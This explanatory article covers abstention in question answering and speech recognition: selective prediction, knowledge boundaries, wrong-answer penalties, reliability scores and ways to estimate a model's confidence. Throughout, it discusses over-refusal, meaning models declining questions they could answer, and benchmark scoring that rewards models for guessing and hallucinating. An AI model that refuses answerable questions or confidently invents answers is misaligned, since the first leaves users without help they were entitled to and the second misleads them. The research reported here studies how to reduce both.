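# Training models to decline what they do not know, in question answering and speech recognition

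## What it means for a model to decline, and what a knowledge boundary is

Abstention, in machine learning, means declining to answer because the answer is likely to be wrong. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often give a confident wrong answer instead. Speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text, similarly produce fluent sentences for sounds they could not identify. Researchers call both kinds of output hallucinations.

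Suppose a user asks who won the 1983 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, and the model replies "Joshua Lederberg". Lederberg was a geneticist who won the prize in 1958, but the 1983 winner was Barbara McClintock. The wrong reply looks just like a right one, so a user who doesn't already know the answer is unlikely to notice the mistake. This example is invented, but documented ones are similar. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for a date and telling it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts in May 2025, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

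Newer models know more, but the problem remains. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall and penalises wrong guesses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads that test in *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' running table of model scores, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It either declines the remaining questions or gets them wrong, and a user would much prefer that it decline.

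Failure to decline is easier to measure in speech recognition, because the correct transcript of a recording with no speech is empty, so any words are wrong. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran 301,317 such recordings through Whisper large-v3, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about a third of the output, probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that the same model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of plain room tone. The two rates come from different audio, and clip length alone can change the rate substantially. Barański and colleagues measured 11.6% on ten-second clips and 62.3% on thirty-second ones.

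### Selective prediction

Selective prediction lets a model answer some inputs and decline the rest, so that the answers it gives are more often right. Formally it takes a pair of functions. One, *f*, produces an answer to the input *x*; the other, *g*, equals 1 where the system should give that answer and 0 where it should decline. Two numbers describe how the pair performs:

- Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers.
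- Selective accuracy is the share of right answers among those the model chose to give.

A model that would get six out of ten questions right if it answered them all could decline more and more of them.

| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 60% |
| Decline four | 6 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 83% |
| Decline eight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

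Declining four questions avoids three errors but loses one correct answer. Researchers use the term over-refusal for declining a question the model would have answered correctly. Declining eight questions raises selective accuracy to 100% but loses four correct answers. Selective accuracy on its own is easy to inflate, because a model can reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. The best row depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one.

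Real systems show the same trade-off. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training data. This version output words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it also recovered 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the base model.

The idea of declining goes back to a cheque-reading machine described in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957). The machine read numerals printed in magnetic ink. Bad printing and electrical noise could make one character look like another, so the design had a channel for each character and one more for rejecting signals that were too ambiguous. A person could then inspect the rejected character.

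*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out the best tradeoff between errors and rejections that any such system can achieve. One of its examples has two equally common classes. Signals from class A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and signals from class B evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. Where they overlap, between 0.5 and 1, class A is twice as likely, so the best guess is always A and is wrong a third of the time. A system that never rejects makes errors on 12.5% of all inputs. Rejecting the whole overlap removes every error but rejects 37.5% of inputs, two thirds of which the system would have guessed correctly. Even an ideal system therefore has to over-refuse somewhat to remove these errors. Chow also showed that the first rejections remove the most errors, and that removing the last few requires rejecting more inputs per error.

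The field takes its current terms, coverage and risk, from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). Risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs, so if every error has a loss of 1, risk is one minus selective accuracy. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied the idea to neural networks as a practical task in which the user sets a tolerable error rate and the method looks for the selection function that meets it with the highest coverage.

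In Chow's machine, the reject channel was separate from the character channels. A language model trained to abstain declines by writing "I don't know" with the same weights that write its answers, so teaching it to decline can also change what it answers. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, cites work by Brahman's group in which fully fine-tuned models declined too much and lost some of their general abilities.

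### Three reasons to decline

Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for any refusal to answer and group the reasons by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge or human values.

Some questions have no answer that anyone could give. Nobody knows who will win the Nobel Prize in 2090, and "When did she win it?" can't be answered until someone says who "she" is. Other questions have an answer that a particular model lacks, such as who won the prize in 1983. Some requests have answers that the model could give but should not, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

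These cases need different treatment. A system can judge whether a question is answerable, or whether a request is dangerous, largely from the words of the request. Whether the model knows the answer depends on the model. One model may know the 1983 winner and a smaller one may not, so a list of questions to decline that suits one can be wrong for the other. Confidence scores are most useful for judging whether the model knows the answer. A model can be highly confident about how to make a poison, and Wen and colleagues point out that confidence is a poor measure of both harm and answerability. From here on, "abstention" and "refusal" mean declining for lack of knowledge, unless otherwise noted.

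### Three knowledge boundaries

A knowledge boundary is the line between the questions that a given model can answer correctly and those it cannot. That sounds simple until one asks what counts as "can". A model may answer a question in one wording and fail it in another. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, deals with this by treating a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs, all of which express the same fact. The model passes a pair if it gives the right answer a probability above some threshold ε. The survey then draws three boundaries, each inside the next:

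- **The outward boundary** encloses the facts that the model gets right in every wording the tester tried.
- **The parametric boundary** encloses the facts stored somewhere in the model's parameters, which at least one possible wording would bring out.
- **The universal boundary** encloses everything that people know and can express as a question with an answer.

Suppose ε is 0.5 in the 1983 prize example. Asked "Who won the 1983 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine?", the model gives "Barbara McClintock" a probability of 0.3. Asked "Which geneticist won the 1983 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, for discovering mobile genetic elements?", it gives that answer 0.9. A tester who tried only the longer wording would place the fact inside the outward boundary, but one who also tried the shorter wording would place it outside. The model's parameters are the same in both tests, and the fact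 is inside the parametric boundary in both cases. The survey calls such a fact prompt-sensitive known knowledge.

An answer from GPT-3.5 shows something close to this. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) records the model's reply to a question about who did *not* receive the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for the law of the photoelectric effect. The model wrote that Einstein did not receive it and, in the next sentence, that he did. The question has billions of right answers, so this is not a clean test of rewording. Still, the right fact was clearly in the model, and the wording led the model to state the opposite as well.

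No finite number of failed wordings can prove that a fact is absent from the parameters, since an untried wording might bring it out. Most methods for estimating the knowledge boundary therefore find the outward one, and a question they mark as unknown may be one the model could have answered if it had been worded differently. Training the model to decline such a question creates over-refusal. Testing more wordings reduces this risk but takes more computing time.

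### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

A recogniser can be unsure of a word for two reasons. The first is that the recording doesn't contain enough information to identify it. Barański and colleagues mention "the sky" and "this guy", which sound nearly alike. If a noisy recording contains one of them and the rest of the sentence doesn't help, even a better recogniser couldn't tell which was said. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The second reason, called epistemic uncertainty, is that the model lacks knowledge it could have learned. For example, a doctor might clearly pronounce the name of a new drug that wasn't in the recogniser's training data. A listener who knew the drug could write the name down at once, and more training would remove the recogniser's uncertainty.

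The early theory contains a pure case of each kind of uncertainty. Chow assumed that the probabilities were fully known, so the uncertainty in his overlapping classes is all data uncertainty. El-Yaniv and Wiener assumed that every input has one definite label, without noise, so their learner is uncertain only because it has seen too few examples. It starts with a fixed collection of rules, keeps every rule that fits the training data, answers where all the remaining rules agree, and declines wherever any two differ. One of the remaining rules must be the true one, so an answer they all agree on can never be wrong. For a finite collection, the guaranteed limit on the share of declined inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* as the number of training examples *m* grows. For infinite collections there is no such limit in general, and El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a case in which a learner that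 must never err has to decline everything. These guarantees do not extend to language models, but disagreement among several plausible answers remains one of the most useful signs that a model does not know.

Either kind of uncertainty can justify declining. A clearer recording or a follow-up question can resolve ambiguous input, while more training or a reference source can supply missing knowledge. The sentences Whisper writes when a recording contains only room tone do not really belong with the confusion between "the sky" and "this guy". The audio is not ambiguous, because nobody spoke, and a better model would write nothing.

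### The training methods

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, during a stage called pretraining. Developers then use some of the following methods to shape how it responds.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model further on prompts paired with the responses the developer wants, raising the probability of every token in those responses. To teach abstention, a developer can replace the model's own wrong answers with "I don't know" and train on the result. Wen and colleagues credit Yang's group with doing this in 2023.

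**A preference pair** consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which is better. When the question is who won the 1983 prize, the correct answer, "Barbara McClintock", ranks above "I don't know", which ranks above the wrong answer, "Joshua Lederberg".

**A reward model** is a separate network that learns from many such pairs to give any response a score *r*. In the usual set-up, the probability that the first response is better is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training fits the scores to the recorded preferences.

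**Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** trains the language model, here called the policy, to produce responses that score highly under the reward model. A separate network predicts each response's score. The update makes a response's tokens more probable if it scores above the prediction and less probable if it scores below. PPO also removes the incentive to change any probability greatly in a single step, which keeps training stable.

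**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** does without the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(*y*₊|*x*)/π₀(*y*₊|*x*) − log π(*y*₋|*x*)/π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ] ).

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one under π, compared with their relative likelihood under π₀. The constant β controls how close π stays to π₀.

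**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. It needs no network to predict scores. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a group of four has one abstention and three wrong answers, the average is −0.75, so the abstention is above average. If the other three answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the abstention is below it. When all four responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. A model that never abstains during sampling also has no chance to learn from an abstention.

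### How a recogniser writes text, and how to count its errors

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder turns a 30-second window of audio into a series of numerical vectors. The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, choosing each from the audio vectors and the text so far, until it produces a token that marks the end. Zolkepli describes the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. This explains why Whisper transcribes sentences where the audio is silent. When the sound carries little information, the decoder relies on what usually comes next in text. It has no token for silence, so it can only handle silence by ending the transcript, and Zolkepli found that it does this poorly.

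The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). One lines up the output with a correct reference transcript, counts the substituted words *S*, the deleted words *D* and the inserted words *I*, and divides by the number of words *N* in the reference:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If the reference is "the sky is clear" and the recogniser writes "this guy is clear", two of four words are wrong and the WER is 50%. Insertions have no upper limit, so the rate can pass 100%. Barański and colleagues added other sounds before or after the speech in short recordings. Whisper's WER reached 104.8% on these recordings, but fell to 8.0% when a separate program first cut out the parts without speech. For a recording with no speech, *N* is zero and the WER is undefined. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts any text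 Whisper outputs for such a recording as a hallucination.

WER also counts an omitted word (a deletion) and a wrong word (a substitution) as one error each. When a recogniser cannot hear a word, leaving it out adds one error, as does a wrong guess, while a correct guess adds none. A developer who trains or selects a recogniser on WER alone therefore rewards guessing.

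## Deciding how much a wrong answer should cost

If a test of a language model gives zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, it rewards guessing, as word error rate does. To make declining worthwhile, a developer has to penalize a wrong answer more than no answer, and the size of that extra penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers.

### The threshold for answering

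Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If a model has probability *q* of getting a question right, answering earns it, on average,

*q* − λ(1 − *q*) = (1 + λ)*q* − λ.

Abstaining earns nothing, so the model should answer when this quantity is above zero, which means when

*q* > λ / (1 + λ).

A wrong answer cancels one right answer when λ = 1 and three when λ = 3, so the threshold for answering rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A model that is 60% likely to be right should therefore answer when λ = 1, where its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, and decline when λ = 3, where answering would give it 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6.

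The three policies from the earlier ten-question example show how the best choice changes:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −6 | −30 |
| Decline four | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Decline eight | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The tie at λ = 3 occurs because declining four questions instead of eight adds three right answers and one wrong one, and at that penalty the wrong answer cancels the three right ones. The same arithmetic applies to Chow's example of two overlapping classes. The best guess in the overlap is right two times in three, so a system should guess there if λ is below 2 and reject if it is above 2.

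An equivalent scheme rewards abstaining instead of penalizing errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* = λ/(1 + λ) for an abstention. A penalty of λ = 3 becomes a 75% credit for abstaining, and the model should guess only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. These scores are just the penalty scheme's scores shifted and rescaled, so the best decision on every question is the same.

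A user is more likely to know how accurate the answers need to be than what λ should be. Setting the threshold equal to a confidence target *p* and solving for the penalty gives

λ = *p* / (1 − *p*).

Targets of 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% therefore imply penalties of 1, 3, 9 and 99, and the penalty grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly lists the penalty for the 75% target as 2.

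*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that follows this rule meets its target. Every question it answers has a *q* above *p*, so the average *q* over those questions is above *p* too. The paper adds that this describes ideal behaviour, and that a real model may misjudge its own chances or may not have learned to follow the rule exactly.

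An ideal model answers only when its chance of being right, *q*, is at least the target, so its overall accuracy is often well above the target. Suppose *q* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With a target of 75%, the model answers a quarter of them and gets 87.5% of those right. If the user only needed 75% accuracy overall, the model could answer every question with *q* above 0.5, which would double its coverage. But only 62.5% of the extra answers would be right, and a user who acts on each answer separately may not want them.

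### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set λ to zero, which makes the threshold zero too, so a model should answer however little it knows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucination persists largely because of this. Kalai and colleagues published the revised version in *Nature* in 2026.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. The model doesn't know which response is right, but it knows that at least one of a finite set of plausible responses is. The probabilities of being right, added up over the set, must therefore come to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above zero and earns more on average than abstaining. For example, someone who guesses a stranger's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, which is better than the zero they would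 score by always saying "I don't know".

Nobody disputes the mathematics, but the argument depends more on whether the tests that developers care about work this way. Kalai and colleagues therefore examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chat responses on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, an abstention would probably score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" response containing factual errors scores 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so tests that reward guessing can lead them to build models that guess.

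Two OpenAI models show how much accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.08 points for a wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. Only a user who regards wrong answers as almost harmless would prefer o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from declining more questions rather than from a lack of knowledge. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

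#### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which each question includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. They want it added to the mainstream tests, since a separate hallucination test can be outweighed by all the others. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, already penalises wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know the rule before they start.

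The preprint gives a good reason for stating the threshold. If a test hides its penalty, a cautious model will score best under one penalty and a bold one under another, and developers will argue over which penalty is correct. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust and do well under all of them, even if the values are arbitrary. The preprint calls this ability behavioural calibration, and a tester can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across several thresholds.

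To see how the rubric changes incentives, the researchers tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations on four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. With no rubric in the prompt, the method reduced accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, although its score at λ = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

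Stating a penalty of 1 in the prompt raised GPT-5's score at that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the two-answer check raised it to 0.30. The other three models also improved at both steps. The check no longer reduced accuracy when the prompt stated a penalty of zero, but this result is weaker because the researchers changed the method for that case. Since the model had no reason to abstain, they had it pick the better of its two answers. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

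#### Objections

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating how reliable a model seems, lists grading as one of three possible causes of hallucination. Another is that developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. A new scoring rule for benchmarks would leave that incentive in place. The third is that, according to a mathematical proof, no language model can match the truth on every input.

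OpenAI's summary of the preprint, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The preprint describes a trivial system that never hallucinates: it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This example is compatible with the impossibility proof, which counts every mismatch with the true answer, including an abstention. The proof rules out a model that answers everything correctly, but not one that avoids false answers by abstaining.

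Better models and web search reduce the number of questions on which a model is unsure, but some facts are unrecorded and some searches fail. In those cases, a model can still expect to score higher by guessing if the test has no penalty for wrong answers.

A harder objection is that people hardly ever state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions points. The three categories are also crude. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift, yet both count as one wrong answer, and a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1983" fits none of them well.

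*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can act on a stated penalty, using prompts alone and no training. The main version offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". An answer with probability *q* of being right scores 2*q* − 1 on average, so answering is worthwhile only when *q* is above 70%. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56.4%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53.3% to 35.5%.

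That leaves selective accuracy at 64.5%, when an ideal model would have reached at least 70%. GPT-5 mini moved in the right direction but still answered too many questions. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles of honest speech, so the payoffs don't explain all of the change. Still, Zong and colleagues found that the stated reward for abstaining had the strongest influence on when models abstained. Getting a model to track a stated target closely takes training, which a later section covers.

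### The reliability score

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ranks a right answer above a refusal, and a refusal above a wrong answer. Its training method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), builds preference pairs from this ranking. OpenAI's published rules for its models contain the same ranking, which Kalai and colleagues call vague. Any penalty λ above zero for a wrong answer satisfies it. With λ = 0.01, a model should answer if it is at least 1% sure, while with λ = 99 it should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. A developer who wants to compare two models therefore needs a numerical penalty as well as the ranking.

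Xu and colleagues count the right answers *N*c, refusals *N*r and wrong answers *N*w among *N* questions, and define four measures:

- **Precision** is *N*c / (*N*c + *N*w), the same quantity as selective accuracy.
- **Accuracy** is *N*c / *N*, the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- **Truthfulness** is (*N*c + *N*r) / *N*, the share on which it avoids a wrong answer.
- **Reliability** is α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × accuracy, where α is a weight between 0 and 1.

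Truthfulness is accuracy plus the refusal rate, which we can write as *U* = *N*r / *N*. Substituting this gives

reliability = accuracy + α*U*.

With α fixed, a right answer earns 1, a refusal earns α and a wrong answer earns 0. This is the abstention-reward scheme described above with *t* = α, so it is equivalent to a penalty of α/(1 − α) for a wrong answer.

The headline version of the score does not fix α. It uses the answer rate, 1 − *U*, and becomes

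reliability = accuracy + *U*(1 − *U*).

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and tested it on the TriviaQA trivia questions. Accuracy was 50.1% and truthfulness was 81.9%. The difference, 31.8 points, is the refusal rate *U*, so *U*(1 − *U*) is 0.318 × 0.682 = 0.217. Adding 21.7 points to the accuracy gives 71.8, the reliability they report.

They chose this weight to push a model that answers nearly everything toward refusing more, and one that refuses a lot toward answering more. The simplified formula shows how strong those pressures are. Suppose a model refuses a small extra share *d* of the questions, which it would have answered correctly with probability *q*. Accuracy then falls by *qd* and *U*(1 − *U*) rises by about (1 − 2*U*)*d*, so refusing raises the score when *q* is below 1 − 2*U*.

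| Current refusal rate | Refusing helps if the chance of being right is below | Equivalent penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | unlimited |
| 10% | 80% | 4 |
| 25% | 50% | 1 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |

Near the top of the table, over-refusal barely lowers the reliability score. If a model that had answered all of 100 questions refuses one it would have got right, accuracy drops by 1 point, *U*(1 − *U*) rises by 0.99 points, and reliability falls by only 0.01 points. A developer who relied on this score would hardly notice that training had removed the first few correct answers.

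Once a model refuses more than 50% of questions, the score penalises it for replacing wrong answers with refusals. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, pointed out this flaw using a test made up entirely of questions the model can't answer. A model that refuses all of them behaves perfectly but scores 0, while by the formula, one that answers half of them wrongly and refuses the rest scores 25.

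On arithmetic questions, the RLKF model got 31.9% right and 11.9% wrong and refused 56.2%, for a reliability score of 56.5. If it had also refused the questions it got wrong, its score would have fallen to 53.6, even though it would have made no errors.

An and Xu suggest a replacement that combines one F1 score for answering with another for abstaining. An F1 score balances how often a decision is right against how many of the relevant cases it covers. Their measure falls whenever a correct refusal turns into a wrong answer, but the tester must record which questions the model could answer before training.

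### When each score suits

The two kinds of score can rank models differently. The table below shows the published results of Xu and colleagues, with fixed-penalty scores calculated from them, per 100 questions. "Fine-tuned" means they trained Llama 2 directly on the preferred responses.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Reliability | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, fine-tuned | 52.4 | 37.8 | 9.8 | 61.2 | 14.6 | −61.0 |
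| Arithmetic, RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 20.0 | −3.8 |
| TriviaQA, no system prompt | 58.9 | 38.8 | 2.3 | 61.1 | 20.1 | −57.5 |
| TriviaQA, RLKF | 50.1 | 18.1 | 31.8 | 71.8 | 32.0 | −4.2 |

RLKF does better on TriviaQA whichever score one uses. On arithmetic, the fine-tuned model scores higher on reliability, but RLKF scores higher under a fixed penalty λ for each wrong answer once λ exceeds about 0.8. The fine-tuned model makes three times as many errors as RLKF, so RLKF is the better choice for a user who considers a wrong answer as harmful as a right answer is useful.

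RLKF can also score lower than another method when α is held fixed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RLKF had a higher headline reliability than Llama 2 with a cautious system prompt, 41.5 against 35.2. The cautious prompt produced fewer right answers but more refusals, and the published figures imply that it scores higher than RLKF when α exceeds about 0.58, which corresponds to a wrong-answer penalty of roughly 1.4.

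A fixed penalty suits any application where someone can say even roughly how bad an error is. It scores each question separately, so it can also serve as a training reward. However, each value of λ represents one attitude to risk, and the conventional λ = 1 won't suit a medical assistant. A fixed penalty can also rank a useless model first. At λ = 3, a model that refused everything would score 0 and beat all four models in the table. That ranking is correct if errors really are that harmful, but it gives a developer little help in telling which model is closest to being useful. Reliability, by contrast, gives a model that refuses everything the lowest possible score.

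That makes reliability a reasonable rough summary when nobody knows how bad an error is and the models refuse similar shares of the questions, well below half. It is a poor choice for tests with many unanswerable questions, where a good model may have to refuse most of the test. If a model gets 50 questions right, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20, turning one of its errors into a refusal raises its reliability. If the test also had 100 unanswerable questions and the model correctly refused them all, the same change would lower its reliability, because the refusal rate would be 60% instead of 20%. A score with a fixed penalty for each error would rise in both cases.

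Both approaches remain in use. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) scores answers +1, −1 and 0. *Twin Worlds* (2026) uses the reliability score unchanged on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, along with accuracy, an F1 score and the abstention rate. Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals is more useful than either score alone, because readers can then apply whatever penalty suits their purpose.

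## Finding the questions a model cannot answer and fine-tuning it to decline them

Under the rule from the previous section, a model answers when its chance of being right, *q*, exceeds λ/(1 + λ). To train a model to follow this rule, a developer has to estimate *q* for thousands of questions. The developer then uses the estimates to decide which questions to pair with an answer in the training data and which to pair with "I don't know".

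### Estimating the chance of a right answer

The most direct method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and check each reply against a known answer. The share of right replies is an estimate of *q*. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) similarly defines a model's ability on a question as its expected accuracy over all the responses it might give. The method needs an answer key and an automatic grader. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counts a reply as right if it contains the reference answer. On TriviaQA, this check agrees with human graders about 90% of the time.

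With few samples, a question the model sometimes answers correctly can look like one it never can. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the chance of seeing no correct answer is 0.8⁵, or 33%, in five tries and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, in ten. More generally, if *q* is the probability of a correct answer, an estimate of it from *m* samples has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*m*). For *q* = 0.5, that is 16 percentage points with ten samples and 5 points with a hundred. Extra samples of a single wording don't show how the model would answer a different one.

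Without an answer key, a developer can still check whether the replies agree with one another. Self-consistency is the share of replies that give the most common answer. A related measure is entropy,

*u* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of replies that give the answer *a*. Ten identical replies have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. The idea is that a model that is making up an answer will make up a different one each time.

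This method fails when a model makes the same mistake consistently. Suppose a model names Joshua Lederberg as the 1983 prizewinner in nine replies out of ten and Barbara McClintock, the actual winner, in the other, so self-consistency is 90% and entropy is 0.33. On another question, the model gives the right answer six times and the same wrong one four times, so self-consistency is 60% and entropy is 0.67. A developer who relied on agreement would train the model to keep naming Lederberg and to decline the question it usually gets right. More samples would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model names Lederberg.

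How often this happens depends on where errors come from. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, hypothesize that when a widely used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be inventing an answer than repeating a false belief it has learned. If so, checking for agreement should catch many errors. They do not extend this hypothesis to questions built around popular misconceptions.

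Using token probabilities takes less computation because it needs only one reply. The model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a system can decline when the lowest or average probability is too small. This requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services hide. The model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer. A correct answer can have a low probability if the model could have phrased it in several ways. Multiple-choice questions avoid this second problem because the reply is a single letter.

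Another method, which Kadavath et al. introduced in 2022, is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true" is called P(True). But the same weights produce the answer and judge it, so a model that has learned a falsehood may well confirm it.

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested these three signals on models that read retrieved documents before answering. A model should have declined the questions that neither the documents nor its own knowledge could answer. In the table, "caught" is the share of those questions that the model declined, and "justified" is the share of its refusals that were correct.

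| Signal | RAAT (Llama 2, 7B): caught | RAAT: justified | ChatQA (Llama 3, 8B): caught | ChatQA: justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, ten replies | 16.3% | 58.4% | 11.3% | 44.0% |
| Lowest token probability | 30.9% | 45.1% | 19.3% | 44.9% |
| P(True) | 6.7% | 32.1% | 61.9% | 42.6% |

The published scores imply that RAAT should have declined about 34% of the questions, so P(True) did no better for that model than declining at random. P(True) was far more useful for ChatQA. Self-consistency produced the most reliable refusals on RAAT but missed five in six of the questions RAAT should have declined, probably in part because all ten replies drew on the same misleading documents.

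The accuracy of a model's stated confidence can also vary widely by subject. In *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-flash, a commercial Alibaba model, whether it was confident in each of its answers. Its replies matched the correct label for 80.1% of financial questions but only 10.6% of medical ones.

The remaining method uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. For each question, the developer records a vector *x* of activations, usually at the last token of the question, and whether the model answered correctly. Logistic regression finds weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) estimates the probability of a correct answer. A flat surface separates the questions the model is predicted to get right from those it is predicted to get wrong,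 and the signed distance from that surface, (*w*·*x* + *b*)/‖*w*‖, serves as a confidence score.

Once trained, a probe can predict whether the model will answer a question correctly before the model starts its reply. It needs the model's weights and a set of questions with known answers, and it is least reliable near the dividing surface. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, sorted TriviaQA questions into ten groups by distance from that surface. In the nearest group, the probe had a less than 60% chance of ranking a question the model got right above one it got wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

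### Turning the estimates into training data

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest estimate. It collects one answer per question from the model and compares it with the answer key. The training target always contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model's own answer matched it and "I am unsure" if it did not. The model therefore still trains on facts it lacked, but they are labelled "I am unsure". In use, the model answers and then adds one of the two statements, so a system can withhold the unsure answers. A variant replaces the answer itself with an expression of uncertainty.

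The evaluation used average precision, which ranks answers from most to least confident and averages the selective accuracy at each point in the list. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-13B trained to decline scored 77.3 in subject areas absent from training, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 74.6 compared with 78.1.

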